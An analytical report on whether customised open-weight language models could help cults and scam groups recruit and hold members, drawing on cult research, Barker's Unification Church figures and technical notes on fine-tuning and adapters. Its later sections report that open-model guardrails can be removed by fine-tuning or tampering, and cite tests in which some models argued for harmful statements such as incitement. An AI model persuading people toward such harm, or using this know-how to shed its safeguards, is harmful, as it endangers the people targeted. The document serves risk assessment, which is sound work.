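# Fine-tuned open models as tools for high-control groups and coercive persuasion

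## High-control groups, coercive persuasion and customised language models

A high-control group governs much of its members' behaviour, relationships and information and makes it hard to leave. Many of the best-known examples are religious groups that most people would call cults, but therapy circles, political sects and sales organisations can work the same way. These groups have always needed people to do their recruiting, befriending and monitoring. A language model, the software behind a chatbot, can take over some of that work because it can write fluent, personal messages to many people at once, at any hour. Anyone with suitable hardware can also download certain models and alter them out of sight of the company that made them. Whether cults, scam operations and extremist movements could use these altered models to recruit, isolate and hold people depends partly on the software, but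 at least as much on what the groups do to people, including a good deal besides talking to them.

### What makes a group high-control

The Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026) uses the term "coercive high-control groups" instead of "cults", partly because "cult" has no agreed definition. The report follows an Australian inquiry that received 291 submissions and 317 questionnaire responses. The committee of state legislators that ran the inquiry also feared that a law against cults would run into human rights problems, and thought the word draws attention to a group's beliefs when the harm comes from its actions. CIFS's *Understanding high-control groups and coercive relationships* (2026), a handbook from an Australian support network, however, keeps both terms, because survivors often meet "cult" first and dropping it can play down what happened to them.

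Defining these groups by their behaviour is also difficult because the behaviours are common. Armies enforce dress codes, churches collect tithes and monasteries restrict movement. The Victorian committee accepted that none of these is necessarily coercive on its own. It looked for a sustained combination of authority concentrated at the top, manufactured dependence, surveillance, isolation, fear and financial exploitation. CIFS distinguishes such groups from merely strict institutions by their deception, suppression of independent thought and deliberate obstacles to leaving. An army recruit, by contrast, knows he is joining an army, has a fair idea of what it will demand and will not lose his family when he is discharged.

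The sociologist of religion Massimo Introvigne, in *The Truth, Please, About Steven Hassan*, objects that indicators of this sort also fit mainstream religions, parties and companies, so the label ends up reflecting what the person applying it thinks of the group's beliefs. He is right about any single indicator. The objection has less force against a definition that requires the whole pattern, and even less if that definition includes what members lose by leaving, which an outsider can investigate without taking a view on doctrine. The boundary is still a matter of degree. The sociologist Janja Lalich, whose list of warning signs is among the most familiar, cautions in *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups* (2025) that the list is not a "cult scale" and cannot settle whether a particular group is a cult.

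### Coercion, persuasion and fraud

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of isolation, monitoring, intimidation and rule-setting that removes a person's freedom to act. Victoria's law treats it as a form of family violence. The Parliament of Victoria committee found close parallels in groups, but noted that in a group authority is spread out, many members enforce the rules, and the perpetrators change. It therefore recommended a separate criminal offence, under which apparent consent would be no defence if coercion had produced it. A chatbot that replaced one recruiter would leave most of a group's system of control in place, because dozens of people who live alongside the member do the watching and punishing that a controlling partner does alone.

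Coercive persuasion is a narrower term. It means changing someone's beliefs while restricting their ability to leave, check claims or consult others. The psychologist Edgar Schein applied it to the treatment of prisoners in Communist China. The main element of his definition, as the Cult Education Institute reproduces it, is "unusually intense and prolonged persuasion" that the prisoners could not avoid. Ordinary persuasion can also be intense, but someone reading a pamphlet can put it down, look up its claims or ask her sister about them. Whether persuasion is coercive therefore depends on the surrounding conditions, not on the strength of the argument. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's opinions in a single conversation measures persuasion, but it doesn't directly measure coercive persuasion unless the participants are also unable to stop, check claims or talk to anyone else,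 which no ethics board would allow.

Fraud relies almost entirely on a false statement to obtain money, so the scheme normally collapses once the victim learns the truth. A member of a high-control group may learn the truth and still stay, because her home, work and marriage depend on her membership. Romance baiting, a type of fraud also called pig butchering, lies somewhere between the two. The swindler builds a close relationship over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. He needs her trust and benefits if she keeps the relationship from her friends, but he does not need her long-term loyalty.

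### Why people change, and why they stay

Four accounts of indoctrination recur in writing on high-control groups. The oldest is based on Chinese prisons and study groups of the 1950s. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) divides indoctrination into three stages: unfreezing, changing and refreezing. Unfreezing weakens whatever keeps a person's beliefs and self-image stable. In the changing stage, the person adopts new beliefs, largely from the people around him. Refreezing fixes those beliefs in place as he acts on them and others approve. For example, a student at one of the Communist Party's Revolutionary Universities would confess his past to a small discussion group, learn to see himself in the group's terms, and then confirm his new identity by publicly denouncing his father.

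Chinese thought reform relied mainly on small groups. According to Schein's *Brainwashing* (1960), Soviet interrogators cut the prisoner off from all company, while the Chinese put him among other prisoners who were at least as far along in their reform as he was. Outside the prisons, study groups of ten to twelve people met in villages, schools and factories, and members competed to expose one another's hidden attitudes. Schein thought it was usually impossible to conceal one's real feelings under that scrutiny. He saw massive outward conformity but found it hard to judge how well the regime had succeeded in creating new convictions.

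Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who studied the same programmes, lists eight features of a thought reform environment in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). The most basic is milieu control, the control of human communication. It covers what people see, hear, read and write, and eventually what they are willing to say to themselves. A group that chooses its members' reading, monitors their phones and requires them to report their own doubts has much of this control. Lifton added that the control never becomes absolute, because outside information keeps getting in.

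Such an environment may do little to change people permanently. Introvigne notes that all forty people in Lifton's study had signed pro-Communist statements, but that only two kept a favourable attitude to Communism after their release and most had complied from fear. If so, their apparent conversion depended heavily on the setting and faded once they left it. Introvigne also describes milieu control as physical isolation and geographic separation, which he says religious groups seldom achieve, whereas Lifton's chapter defines it by communication. A chatbot cannot physically isolate anyone, but if milieu control mainly depends on which voices reach a person, a chatbot on a phone could provide a fair amount of it. Lifton's wording favours this second reading, but his evidence comes from people under the power of a police state, so it cannot show that controlling communication would work without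 that power.

In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki shifted the focus from joining to leaving. He wanted to salvage the concept of brainwashing, whose meaning sociologists dispute (*Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing*, 2020), by treating it as only one of several things that raise exit costs. Exit costs are what a member would lose by leaving, such as family, money, work, status or a sense of purpose. For instance, people born into new religious movements often put off leaving to avoid breaking with their parents, according to the interview study described in Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016).

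Researchers can in principle measure exit costs. If a member would leave for $10,000 this year and only for $100,000 next year, her exit costs have risen tenfold. Purely emotional costs are harder to price, though Zablocki thought they were no harder to measure than prejudice or self-esteem. His critic Dick Anthony, a psychologist, asked why, if the idea was right, nobody had shown that members of such groups leave at lower rates than members of other new religions. Zablocki replied that turnover is the wrong measure, because an organisation can lose most of its recruits and still hold a small core very tightly. That reply is fair, but somebody still has to collect data on individual members to test the theory.

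Lalich's idea of bounded choice explains why the people in that core do not usually feel trapped. She took it from the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the observation that people reason well enough within the limits of what they know. A member of a closed belief system still makes choices, and they fit her highest aims as the system defines them, even when they look senseless from outside. For example, someone who has come to believe that using medicine shows a lack of faith may refuse an operation and feel that she chose freely.

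These accounts differ on how much belief matters. In Schein's and Lifton's, the group changes what a person thinks. Zablocki's account can explain a member who no longer believes but stays because everyone she knows is in the group. A persuasive language model is much more useful to a group that holds its members through belief than to one that holds them through housing, employment and kinship.

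### The BITE model and its validation

The most widely used checklist of controlling behaviour is the BITE model, developed by Steven Hassan, an American counsellor and expert witness who belonged to Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church in the 1970s. *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (Hassan, 2020) lists dozens of practices under four headings: behaviour, information, thought and emotion. A group controls behaviour when it dictates where members live, how long they sleep and whom they may marry. It controls information by lying to recruits, discouraging contact with critics and former members, and having members spy on one another. It controls thought through black-and-white doctrine, loaded vocabulary and techniques for shutting down doubt. It controls emotion by inducing guilt, swinging between lavish praise and condemnation, and teaching that terrible things happen to those who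 leave. Hassan considers a group more controlling the more of these practices it shows.

Hassan had used the model for some thirty years before he tested it statistically in this doctoral dissertation. He wrote 132 statements about life in a group, and respondents rated how often each had applied to them, from "never" to "always". The online survey was begun by 1,044 people. He then ran a principal component analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions along which many answers vary together. One dimension accounted for 35% of the variation, and he named it "authoritarian control". He also reported high internal consistency. The dissertation gives Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when answers to a questionnaire's items vary together, as .93 in some places and .98 in others.

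These results support less than they appear to. Alpha rises with the number of items. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, standardised alpha is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so 132 items with an average correlation of just 0.1 give an alpha of about 0.94. The single large dimension means that people who report one kind of control tend to report the others. It does not support the division into four headings, and Hassan himself concluded that the four come close to measuring one thing.

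The study cannot show whether the checklist distinguishes high-control groups from strict but ordinary ones, which is what anyone applying it to a new group wants to know. The respondents were a convenience sample. Around 60% had been born or raised in a high-control group, and most of those came from just two, the Mormons and the Jehovah's Witnesses. Hassan concedes that the survey may have attracted people who already knew his books. Introvigne adds that it had no valid comparison group and relied on people who already thought of themselves as victims. Although he has long opposed Hassan's whole approach, he is right about the comparison group. BITE is a handy inventory of practices to look for, but a score on it is weak evidence of whether a group is high-control.

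### Six tasks, and how far text alone can carry them

To judge what a language model could contribute to a high-control group, we can divide the group's work into six tasks: finding targets, befriending them, persuading them, isolating them, retaining them, and extracting money or obedience. Scam operations and extremist movements carry out some of the same tasks, in different proportions.

| Task | Within reach of text alone | Needs people, places or institutions |
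|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Noticing from what people write that they are lonely, bereaved or in upheaval | Introductions by friends and relatives |
| Befriending | Attentive conversation at any hour, for weeks | Shared meals, physical company, a circle of friends |
| Persuading | Almost all of it | A room in which everyone else already agrees |
| Isolating | Casting doubt on relatives and outside sources, filling a person's free time | Group housing, supervision, confiscated phones |
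| Retaining | Reassurance, reminders, warnings about life outside | Control over home, job and marriage, shunning by real relatives |
| Extracting money or obedience | Requests for payment, instructions, threats to reveal a confession | Supervised labour, physical punishment |

Text is most effective in the first three rows, but evidence from former members suggests that personal relationships are more effective even there. In the questionnaire results behind the Parliament of Victoria's *Impact of high-control groups revealed* (2025), 38% of respondents had come into their group through a friend or family member, someone they were likely to trust already. A stranger's account can also build trust, but it has to start from nothing. The Victorian committee described online platforms as a growing route into these groups, and CIFS describes people who follow an account for months, absorbing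 its vocabulary and worldview, before anyone from the group contacts them.

Physical means matter more in the lower rows of the table. In the Parliament of Victoria's *Lived experiences of cults and high-control groups*, 94.9% of respondents reported psychological harm, 85.8% personal restrictions and 52.4% physical harm. Respondents chose whether to answer, so the percentages do not describe all members of such groups, but they indicate that many groups rely on means that a text message cannot provide. The committee found that groups typically use violence, sexual abuse and the denial of medical care to enforce compliance.

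The division is less clear than it looks in a table. A woman convinced that her parents are dangerous will stop calling them without anyone taking away her phone. Hassan distinguishes the real consequences of leaving, such as shunning and the loss of a job, from imagined ones, such as damnation, madness or incurable disease. Words alone can create fear of the imagined ones. Software may also add its own deterrent, since a person who has grown attached to a chatbot stands to lose it by leaving.

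### What "customised" means

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are usually billions of numbers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people can access it only through a service where the developer can monitor use and ban accounts.

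There are two main ways to customise a language model, whether open or closed. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before a conversation starts. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples and, unlike a system prompt, changes the model's parameters. A church that wants a model to answer in the manner of its pastor could put that instruction in a system prompt or fine-tune the model on thousands of the pastor's sermons. Developers of closed models have at times offered fine-tuning under their own supervision, so a fine-tuned model is not necessarily open.

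Most developers also build in guardrails, which are trained refusals and external filters meant to stop harmful use. The developer of a closed model maintains these guardrails, but whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use filters and can weaken the refusals by fine-tuning. This is the usual reason for particular concern about open models, and it is a good one for tasks that guardrails can recognise as harmful, such as writing a threat. Much of recruitment, however, uses messages that look harmless. A hiking club could send somebody new in town the same warm invitation to supper as a group that intends to take the newcomer's savings. CIFS describes recruitment as a series of small steps that each seem reasonable at the time. A filter that examines one message at a time therefore has little to detect, and a group may find an ordinary closed model sufficient.

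### Testing whether a threat is plausible

It is hard to say whether a cult would bother to use a chatbot. The relevant considerations are motive, ability, cost, advantage over the alternatives, and documented use.

Motive varies by task as well as by actor. A scam operation wants only money from strangers, while a religious group wants members and may value personal contact for its own sake. Ability depends on whether anyone in the organisation can set up and maintain such a system. Writing a system prompt takes an afternoon and no special training, but fine-tuning a model and keeping it running for hundreds of users takes more time and skill. A group must also consider the cost of computing and staff, and the risk that an exposed chatbot will embarrass it or give investigators a written record of its methods.

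Many alarming scenarios weaken when customised open-weight models are compared with the alternatives. Before anyone has a practical reason to choose one, it has to beat both human recruiters and closed models. Human recruiters may cost a high-control group almost nothing. As a member of the Unification Church, Hassan worked 18 to 21 hours a day, seven days a week, without pay, and he recruited others. A group with unpaid labour like this saves little by automating it, and might even lose something, because recruiting friends deepens members' own commitment. CIFS lists such complicity among the factors that keep members in a group. A criminal business that must house, feed and guard its workers could save more by automating. Closed models are generally more capable and easier to use than open ones, but they are subject to the developer's oversight.

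Documented use is the strongest evidence, but misuse of open models is harder to document. The developer of a closed model can detect misuse and publish what it finds, whereas nobody can do this for a model running on a private computer. A lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones, though it is not evidence of harm. Even in a well-documented case, it matters which of the six tasks the model performed and whether its customisation made any difference. A sect that drafts its leaflets with an ordinary commercial chatbot is using AI to recruit, but this does not show that fine-tuned open models are dangerous.

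## Recruitment without AI: the Unification Church workshops

To judge how good a chatbot would be at recruiting for a high-control group, we need to know how good people are at it. The best figures come from Unification Church workshops in London in 1979. Sun Myung Moon founded the Church in Seoul in 1954. In the West it was notorious for its mass weddings and for its young members, known as Moonies, who sold flowers in the street and invited strangers to residential workshops. Many parents and journalists believed that the workshops brainwashed people. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested that belief in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984).

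### Barker's study

A Church member invited Barker to study the movement after complaining to her that a sociologist due to speak about it knew it only through the press and a disaffected former member. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, recalls that she needed about two years to secure her terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of British members from which to draw a random sample. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and she gave questionnaires to members and to control groups of outsiders. The data catalogue entry by Field, *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*, lists 224 British members, 217 workshop guests and 1,621 applicants. Most usefully, she tracked what became of more than a thousand people who attended a workshop in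 the London area in 1979.

Few researchers at the time had followed the people who declined to join. Stark and John Lofland had studied the Church in California in the 1960s. Stark later conceded that they had collected far too little information on people who spent time with the group but never joined, so they could not properly test their explanation of why others joined.

Barker's closeness to the Church calls for some caution. She defended scholars who attended conferences it sponsored, and her opponents called her a cult apologist. That concern applies more to her interpretation of the interviews than to her count of who joined, and an American psychologist who followed 104 potential converts around the same time got very similar results.

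### What happened at a workshop

The workshops were less extreme than their reputation suggested. According to the economist Iannaccone (2006), in *The Market for Martyrs*, Barker found no evidence that the Church kidnapped, confined or coerced recruits, or kept them from sleeping. But her book describes a good deal of pressure. According to Sexton's (1984) review of it, *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, members smothered the guest with affection, never left him alone, gave him no time to reflect and withheld important facts about the Church.

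*Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984) describes an anthropologist's undercover visit to the Church's camp in northern California, where she posed as a schoolteacher who had wandered in. She got up at 8.30 or 9, ate well, and heard three lectures a day, with songs before and after each. Between lectures, the group played volleyball and held a talent show, for which the others urged her to choreograph a dance. She had about five minutes to invent it and teach it to fifteen people, and at least a dozen people told her afterwards how great it was. One evening everyone in her group had to name the best part of the day. She had most enjoyed the volleyball but thought that would sound shallow, so she said she had enjoyed meeting a lot of nice people.

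Galanti thought the doctrine ridiculous and silently criticised the lectures throughout. But after two and a half days she had grown attached to two of the women and felt guilty about deceiving them. When a friend who had once been a member came to collect her, Galanti told the friend, "remind me again what's so bad about the Moonies".

The Church was not always honest about who it was. One recruit, interviewed in The Harvard Crimson's *The Road Not Taken*, went to a farm run by the "Creative Community Project". On about the fifth day, he learned from a book he was not supposed to open that his hosts were the Unification Church. Sexton reports that 18% of the American members in Barker's book realised whose church it was only after joining. By the time of Galanti's visit, the San Francisco centre had a sign on the building and made guests sign a release naming the Church.

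### The arithmetic of one lasting member

Sexton reports Barker's finding that, of people who attended a two-day workshop, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Barker's 1989 handbook on new religions, as quoted in the research notes collected in *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, gives 8% and just under 4%. Iannaccone adds that fewer than one in 200 of all the people who ever visited a centre remained two years later. If nearly all lasting members had attended a workshop, we can use these figures to estimate the number of visitors.

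| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Visited a centre | About 8,000 or more | Unknown |
| Attended a two-day workshop | 1,000 | About 12% or less |
| Joined for more than a week | 80 to 100 | 8–10% |
| Full-time members after two years | Just under 40 | 40–50% |

The Church therefore needed at least 200 visitors and about 25 workshop guests to gain one lasting member. Of those visitors, about 175 never went to a workshop, about 23 went but did not join, and one or two joined and later left. The Church lost by far the most people before the workshop, but the workshop lost at least as large a share of those who attended. Nine out of ten guests did not join, although they had already agreed to give up a weekend.

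These figures do not count the people whom members approached in the street. If one in twenty of those people visited a centre (a guess, purely for illustration), members approached 4,000 people for each one who joined and stayed. The figures also overstate how many members stayed. Barker's handbook says that by the mid-1980s at least 999 of every 1,000 people who visited a centre in 1979 had resisted the Church's persuasion, which raises the number of visitors per lasting member from 200 to at least 1,000.

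The Church's own targets were much more optimistic. A critique of Hassan in *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* points out that his Unification Church centre in New York expected each member to bring in one new member a month, and that he recruited two in his first three months. A group of 150 that met the target for a year and lost nobody would grow to more than 600,000. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, the station was flooded with complaints from indignant listeners.

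### Brainwashing or choice

From the mid-1970s, parents paid "deprogrammers", sometimes tens of thousands of dollars, to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they renounced the group. This was easier to defend if the workshops had taken away the children's ability to choose. Barker's (1986) review of the research, *Religious Movements*, found that those who accepted the brainwashing explanation were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, and those who rejected it were mostly sociologists, with a few exceptions on each side.

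Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist, and Richard Ofshe were among those who applied the idea to new religions. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, a paper from their side of the dispute, describes thought reform as a programme that selects, sequences and coordinates many influence tactics over days to years. On this view no single tactic has to be remarkable, so Galanti's pleasant weekend could be the first step.

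Barker concluded that the truth lay "considerably nearer the rational-choice pole" than the brainwashing one. Nine in ten guests could refuse, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years, so the Church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. She also criticised the evidence for brainwashing because it relied heavily on deprogrammed former members, who were considerably more hostile to their old groups than people who had left by themselves. The sociologist Robbins went further in *Constructing Cultist "Mind Control"*, arguing that talk of coercive persuasion disguised a conflict over the threat these movements posed to established norms and institutions.

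Low recruitment rates, however, only refute the claim that the method works on nearly everyone. A technique can fail with 96 people out of a hundred and still have a powerful effect on the other four, and four is a lot when they give up their careers after a weekend with strangers. It is also unclear how far someone chose a church if she did not know which church it was. A clear head is hard to treat as proof of a free choice, because Galanti kept hers and the weekend still influenced her.

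The best reply to Barker is Zablocki's theory of exit costs, which holds that control operates mainly on people who have already joined. If so, we can learn little about it from the number of workshop guests who declined to join. Barker's side can answer that most joiners soon left too, and that a large majority of the first cohort born into the movement has since left, although these people presumably had more family to lose than any convert. The second finding is a bigger problem for Zablocki's theory than the first, since someone who leaves after six months has had little time to build up exit costs.

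Barker's figures seem decisive against the popular idea of brainwashing, in which an ordinary person loses her will over a weekend. They are much less informative about the small core that stayed for ten years. A chatbot as persuasive as the London workshops would also fail with most people who volunteered to listen to it, and any hold the group later had over the rest would need a separate explanation.

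### Who joins, and through whom

Barker found no type of person who was especially easy to recruit. By Sexton's account, the members were mostly middle-class people in their twenties, often from happy families, with no obvious signs of unusual suggestibility. Many had a dip in happiness and self-confidence later in life than is normal. The questionnaire answer that best separated members from everyone else was about their ideals before they met the Church. They had wanted "something" but did not know what. A language model could search people's posts for such remarks, but the remarks also fit a great many young people who will never join anything.

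Relationships predict joining better than liking the doctrine does. Iannaccone recounts that when Lofland and Stark studied the Church's first American mission, it had a dozen members and had not yet converted a stranger. The first three converts were neighbours who befriended the missionary after she rented a room from one of them. Some of their husbands followed, then the husbands' friends from work. Lectures, press releases, radio spots and public meetings won no converts. Many people liked the doctrine but never joined, and nearly all of them had close ties to outsiders who disapproved. Those who did join had often just moved to San Francisco, away from family and friends. Iannaccone says scores of later studies found the same pattern in groups from the Hare Krishna to the Mormons.

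The London workshops recruited strangers, but Galanti's account suggests that much of what a workshop did was turn strangers into friends very quickly, with the doctrine coming later. Barker gives doctrine more credit, writing in *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) that the religious teaching drew a considerable number of converts and may have played a significant part for the majority. Both views can be true if the teaching attracts people and the friendships keep them there long enough to take it seriously.

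More recent evidence, including the questionnaire from the Parliament of Victoria inquiry, also points to personal ties. Doherty (2026), in *Anti-Cultism Down Under*, calls the inquiry's conclusions biased and unsubstantiated, but on personal ties they agree with research by people who reject the whole idea of brainwashing. A researcher writing for CREST, a British centre for security research, notes that the contact that makes a newcomer feel special can come from one companion, several members, or even intense virtual contact with someone. A chatbot might therefore be able to provide it, although the researcher does not say how often virtual contact is enough.

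### Why people leave

Most groups have a high turnover, according to CREST. The early excitement fades, converts discover things that nobody told them at the start, and each reaches the point of leaving for personal reasons. The Open University's *How to get someone out of a cult*, by the religious studies scholar Suzanne Newcombe, describes some people who leave gradually and others who leave suddenly after the leader acts unethically or turns out to be a fraud. Sometimes several leave together.

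Friends and relatives outside the movement also matter when members leave. Newcombe cites a study of members' families in which those who eventually left said that close family bonds outside the movement had been important. She recommends keeping in touch, even if only at birthdays and Christmas. The recruit on the Californian farm got out by telephoning a friend and asking to be picked up. A group that wants to keep people therefore has good reason to weaken such ties, and a chatbot that criticised a member's family every evening could help it do so from a distance.

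### What would be hard to hand to a text model

A model could take over the invitations, the follow-up messages and most of the teaching. Galanti's introduction to the Church was a videotape, so some of the teaching was already done without a person. Compliments also work in text. Galanti recognised the flattery as a technique while it was happening and still felt good, so knowing that a chatbot is programmed to be nice might not protect its user much.

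The savings would be smaller than they appear from the funnel. If one member accompanied each guest for the two days of a workshop, gaining one lasting member from every 25 guests would take 50 days of work. A program that handled every invitation in London would not reduce that work, and might increase it if easy invitations brought in less interested guests.

The recruitment work in those 50 days depended on several people being in one place. Galanti gave up her honest answer about the volleyball because a circle of people was waiting to hear it, and she danced because fifteen others would dance with her. A group chat full of invented members could imitate some of that agreement, but the user could close it and have supper with friends who thought it was nonsense, whereas everyone at supper in the camp was a member or a fellow guest.

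Shared premises are not always necessary. Newcombe mentions Twin Flames Universe, which sells online courses in finding a soulmate. Former members say it controlled every aspect of their lives, which the group disputes, and they seem to have found company there at first. Unification Church members lived together, worked full time for the movement and married partners whom Moon had picked. A text model could encourage someone to accept that life, but it could not provide the household, job or spouse they would lose by leaving.

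## What customising an open-weight model can and cannot do

A group that wanted its own chatbot could write a system prompt for a model, connect the model to the group's documents, fine-tune it on example conversations, or train it against a reward model, which is a second model that scores replies. A system prompt and a searchable collection of documents would probably cover most of what the group wants from a chatbot, although fine-tuning and reward training usually attract the most concern because they alter the model itself.

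### Four kinds of customisation

A system prompt can give the chatbot a name, a tone, a summary of the group's teaching and a list of subjects to avoid. The operator can rewrite the prompt in minutes and test it immediately. However, the prompt becomes a smaller part of the model's input as a conversation grows, so its influence can fade.

Document retrieval adds a search engine to the model. The operator splits the group's books and sermons into short passages, and a program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks whether members may marry outsiders, the program finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and puts them into the model's input next to it. If the leader changes his mind about marriage, someone only has to replace the relevant document.

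In supervised fine-tuning, the operator collects messages, each paired with the desired reply, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make such replies more likely. A model learns conversational style well this way, including vocabulary, warmth and when to ask a question. It learns facts less reliably, because a doctrine that appears in a few dozen examples competes with everything the model already learned from ordinary text.

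Reward training needs scores instead of model answers. People rate many replies, or the operator records what happened after each one, and the reward model learns to predict the result. The operator can then have the main model draft several replies and send only the one with the highest predicted score, which leaves its parameters alone. Or he can train the main model to write high-scoring replies, usually by maximising the average of

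*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)]

Here *r* is the predicted score of reply *y* to message *x*, while *π* and *π*₀ are the probabilities of that reply under the trained and the original model. *β* sets the penalty for moving away from the original. Without this penalty, the model tends to drift towards odd text that scores well but doesn't persuade people. Large experiments on political opinion have measured gains from reward training, but measuring loyalty to a group takes years, rather than the minutes needed to measure a change of opinion.

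| Method | Changes the parameters? | Data | Hardware | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | A page or two of instructions | Whatever runs the model | Clear writing |
| Document retrieval | No | The group's texts in digital form | The same, plus a searchable index | Some programming, or a ready-made tool |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Hundreds or thousands of good replies | One powerful graphics card for a small model, several for a large one | Experience in training models and checking the results |
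| Reward training | Usually | Thousands of scored replies or recorded outcomes | More than fine-tuning, because two models run together | Specialist knowledge |

The amounts are rough and grow with the size of the model.

### Memory and adapters

To run a model privately, a group needs a machine with enough memory to hold it. The memory in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits cuts the memory to a quarter but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

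| Size of model | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 35 GB |

The smallest of these would fit on an ordinary laptop. The largest needs at least two data-centre cards such as Nvidia's H100, which has 80 GB of memory. Consistent with these estimates, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, ran Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on a single H100. Its 32 billion parameters take up 64 GB at 16 bits each.

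The conversation also takes up memory. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, stores about 131 kilobytes for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A conversation at the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens takes up 17 GB, slightly more than the model itself at 16 bits. An operator running many conversations this long at once needs that much memory for each, unless he shortens the text given to the model.

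Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the program keeps several extra numbers for each parameter it adjusts. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. People with less hardware usually train an adapter instead, which is a small set of new parameters added to the model while its original parameters stay fixed.

A language model consists largely of matrices, which are grids of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 adapter replaces this matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096. The training program adjusts only *A* and *B*, which together have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 entries, about 0.8% as many as *W*.

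If the same proportion held throughout an 8-billion-parameter model, the adapter would have about 62 million parameters and fit in a 125 MB file. Training it would take about 17 GB plus some working memory, which a good gaming computer can provide. The small size also limits the adapter, because at rank 16 it can change a matrix's output in at most sixteen independent directions. That is usually enough to teach a model a way of speaking, but it is poorly suited to storing a large body of doctrine.

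### What models do before anyone alters them

A group has reason to remove a model's guardrails only if they would otherwise stop it. In December 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, tested how well guardrails work in 17 open-weight models for *The Safety Divide*. The ten prompts included requests for Holocaust denial, help with making explosives, and the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops. Some were direct requests, while others were presented as coming from a student or being for a book. Each model answered each prompt ten times, which produced 1,700 replies.

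Software searched the replies for phrases of refusal, for phrases of evasion such as "for educational purposes only", and for harmful words. If *R*, *E* and *H* are the rates at which these turned up, the score was

*w*ᵣ*R* + *w*ₑ(1 − *E*) + (1 − *w*ᵣ − *w*ₑ)(1 − *H*)

The weight on refusal, *w*ᵣ, was higher for prompts that the ADL thought a model should always refuse. Under this formula, a model that refuses everything gets full marks whatever the weights, while one that never refuses but always gives a harmless, informative answer gets only 1 − *w*ᵣ. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99 out of 100, partly because it refused almost every prompt, and the ADL left it out of most of its results.

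Among the other open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 did best with 84 and Google's Gemma-3 did worst with 57. The ADL counted 68% of the replies about untraceable guns and silencers as harmful, 44% of those about synagogues and gun shops, and 14% of those to the request for Holocaust denial. It also tested two closed OpenAI models for comparison. GPT-4o scored 94, but the newer GPT-5 scored 75, lower than Phi-4. The ADL thinks this is partly because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o would have refused.

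Searching for words is a crude way to detect harm, because the list of hate-speech terms included "racist" and "discriminate", which also appear in replies that condemn racism. The ADL added some human review, but it calls the study exploratory and concedes that its sample of models was not representative. It also did not report settings such as the system prompt. Ten runs are few, since a model that refuses a prompt a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of never refusing it in ten runs.

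The ADL's test suggests that open models vary widely in how well they refuse harmful requests, and that many refuse badly. The ADL only prompted the models, so the test does not measure what fine-tuning adds. It covered antisemitism, weapons and extremism, so it is more relevant to an extremist movement than to a sect that wants to befriend lonely students.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, ran a test that comes closer to recruitment. Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade someone of a statement and recorded whether the models tried. The 600 statements fell into six categories, from harmless facts and opinions through conspiracy theories to incitement to murder and human trafficking. GPT-4o played the listener, whose initial belief in the statement was at most 20 out of 100. GPT-4o also judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. On a sample that three researchers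 labelled by hand, its judgements matched theirs 84% of the time.

Every model tried to persuade the listener of the harmless facts and opinions. GPT-4o also argued for 59 of the 100 clearly harmful statements, but it refused every time the researchers asked it directly to help with the same acts. The closed models GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash argued for most of the harmful statements. Of the two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly all of the harmful requests, and Qwen3-32B often replied without either refusing or arguing the case.

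Results like these go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro did so on about 90% at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one. The study did not retest any open-weight models. All the listeners in both studies were programs, so the results measure whether a model will try to persuade, not whether it would succeed.

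For high-control groups, the most important result is that every model argued for harmless opinions. That someone would enjoy a study group is also a harmless opinion, so guardrails are unlikely to hinder a group until it wants a chatbot to threaten members or talk them out of medical treatment. Even then, guardrails on a downloaded model can be removed. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers managed to tamper with the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested.

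### Why filtering the training data does little here

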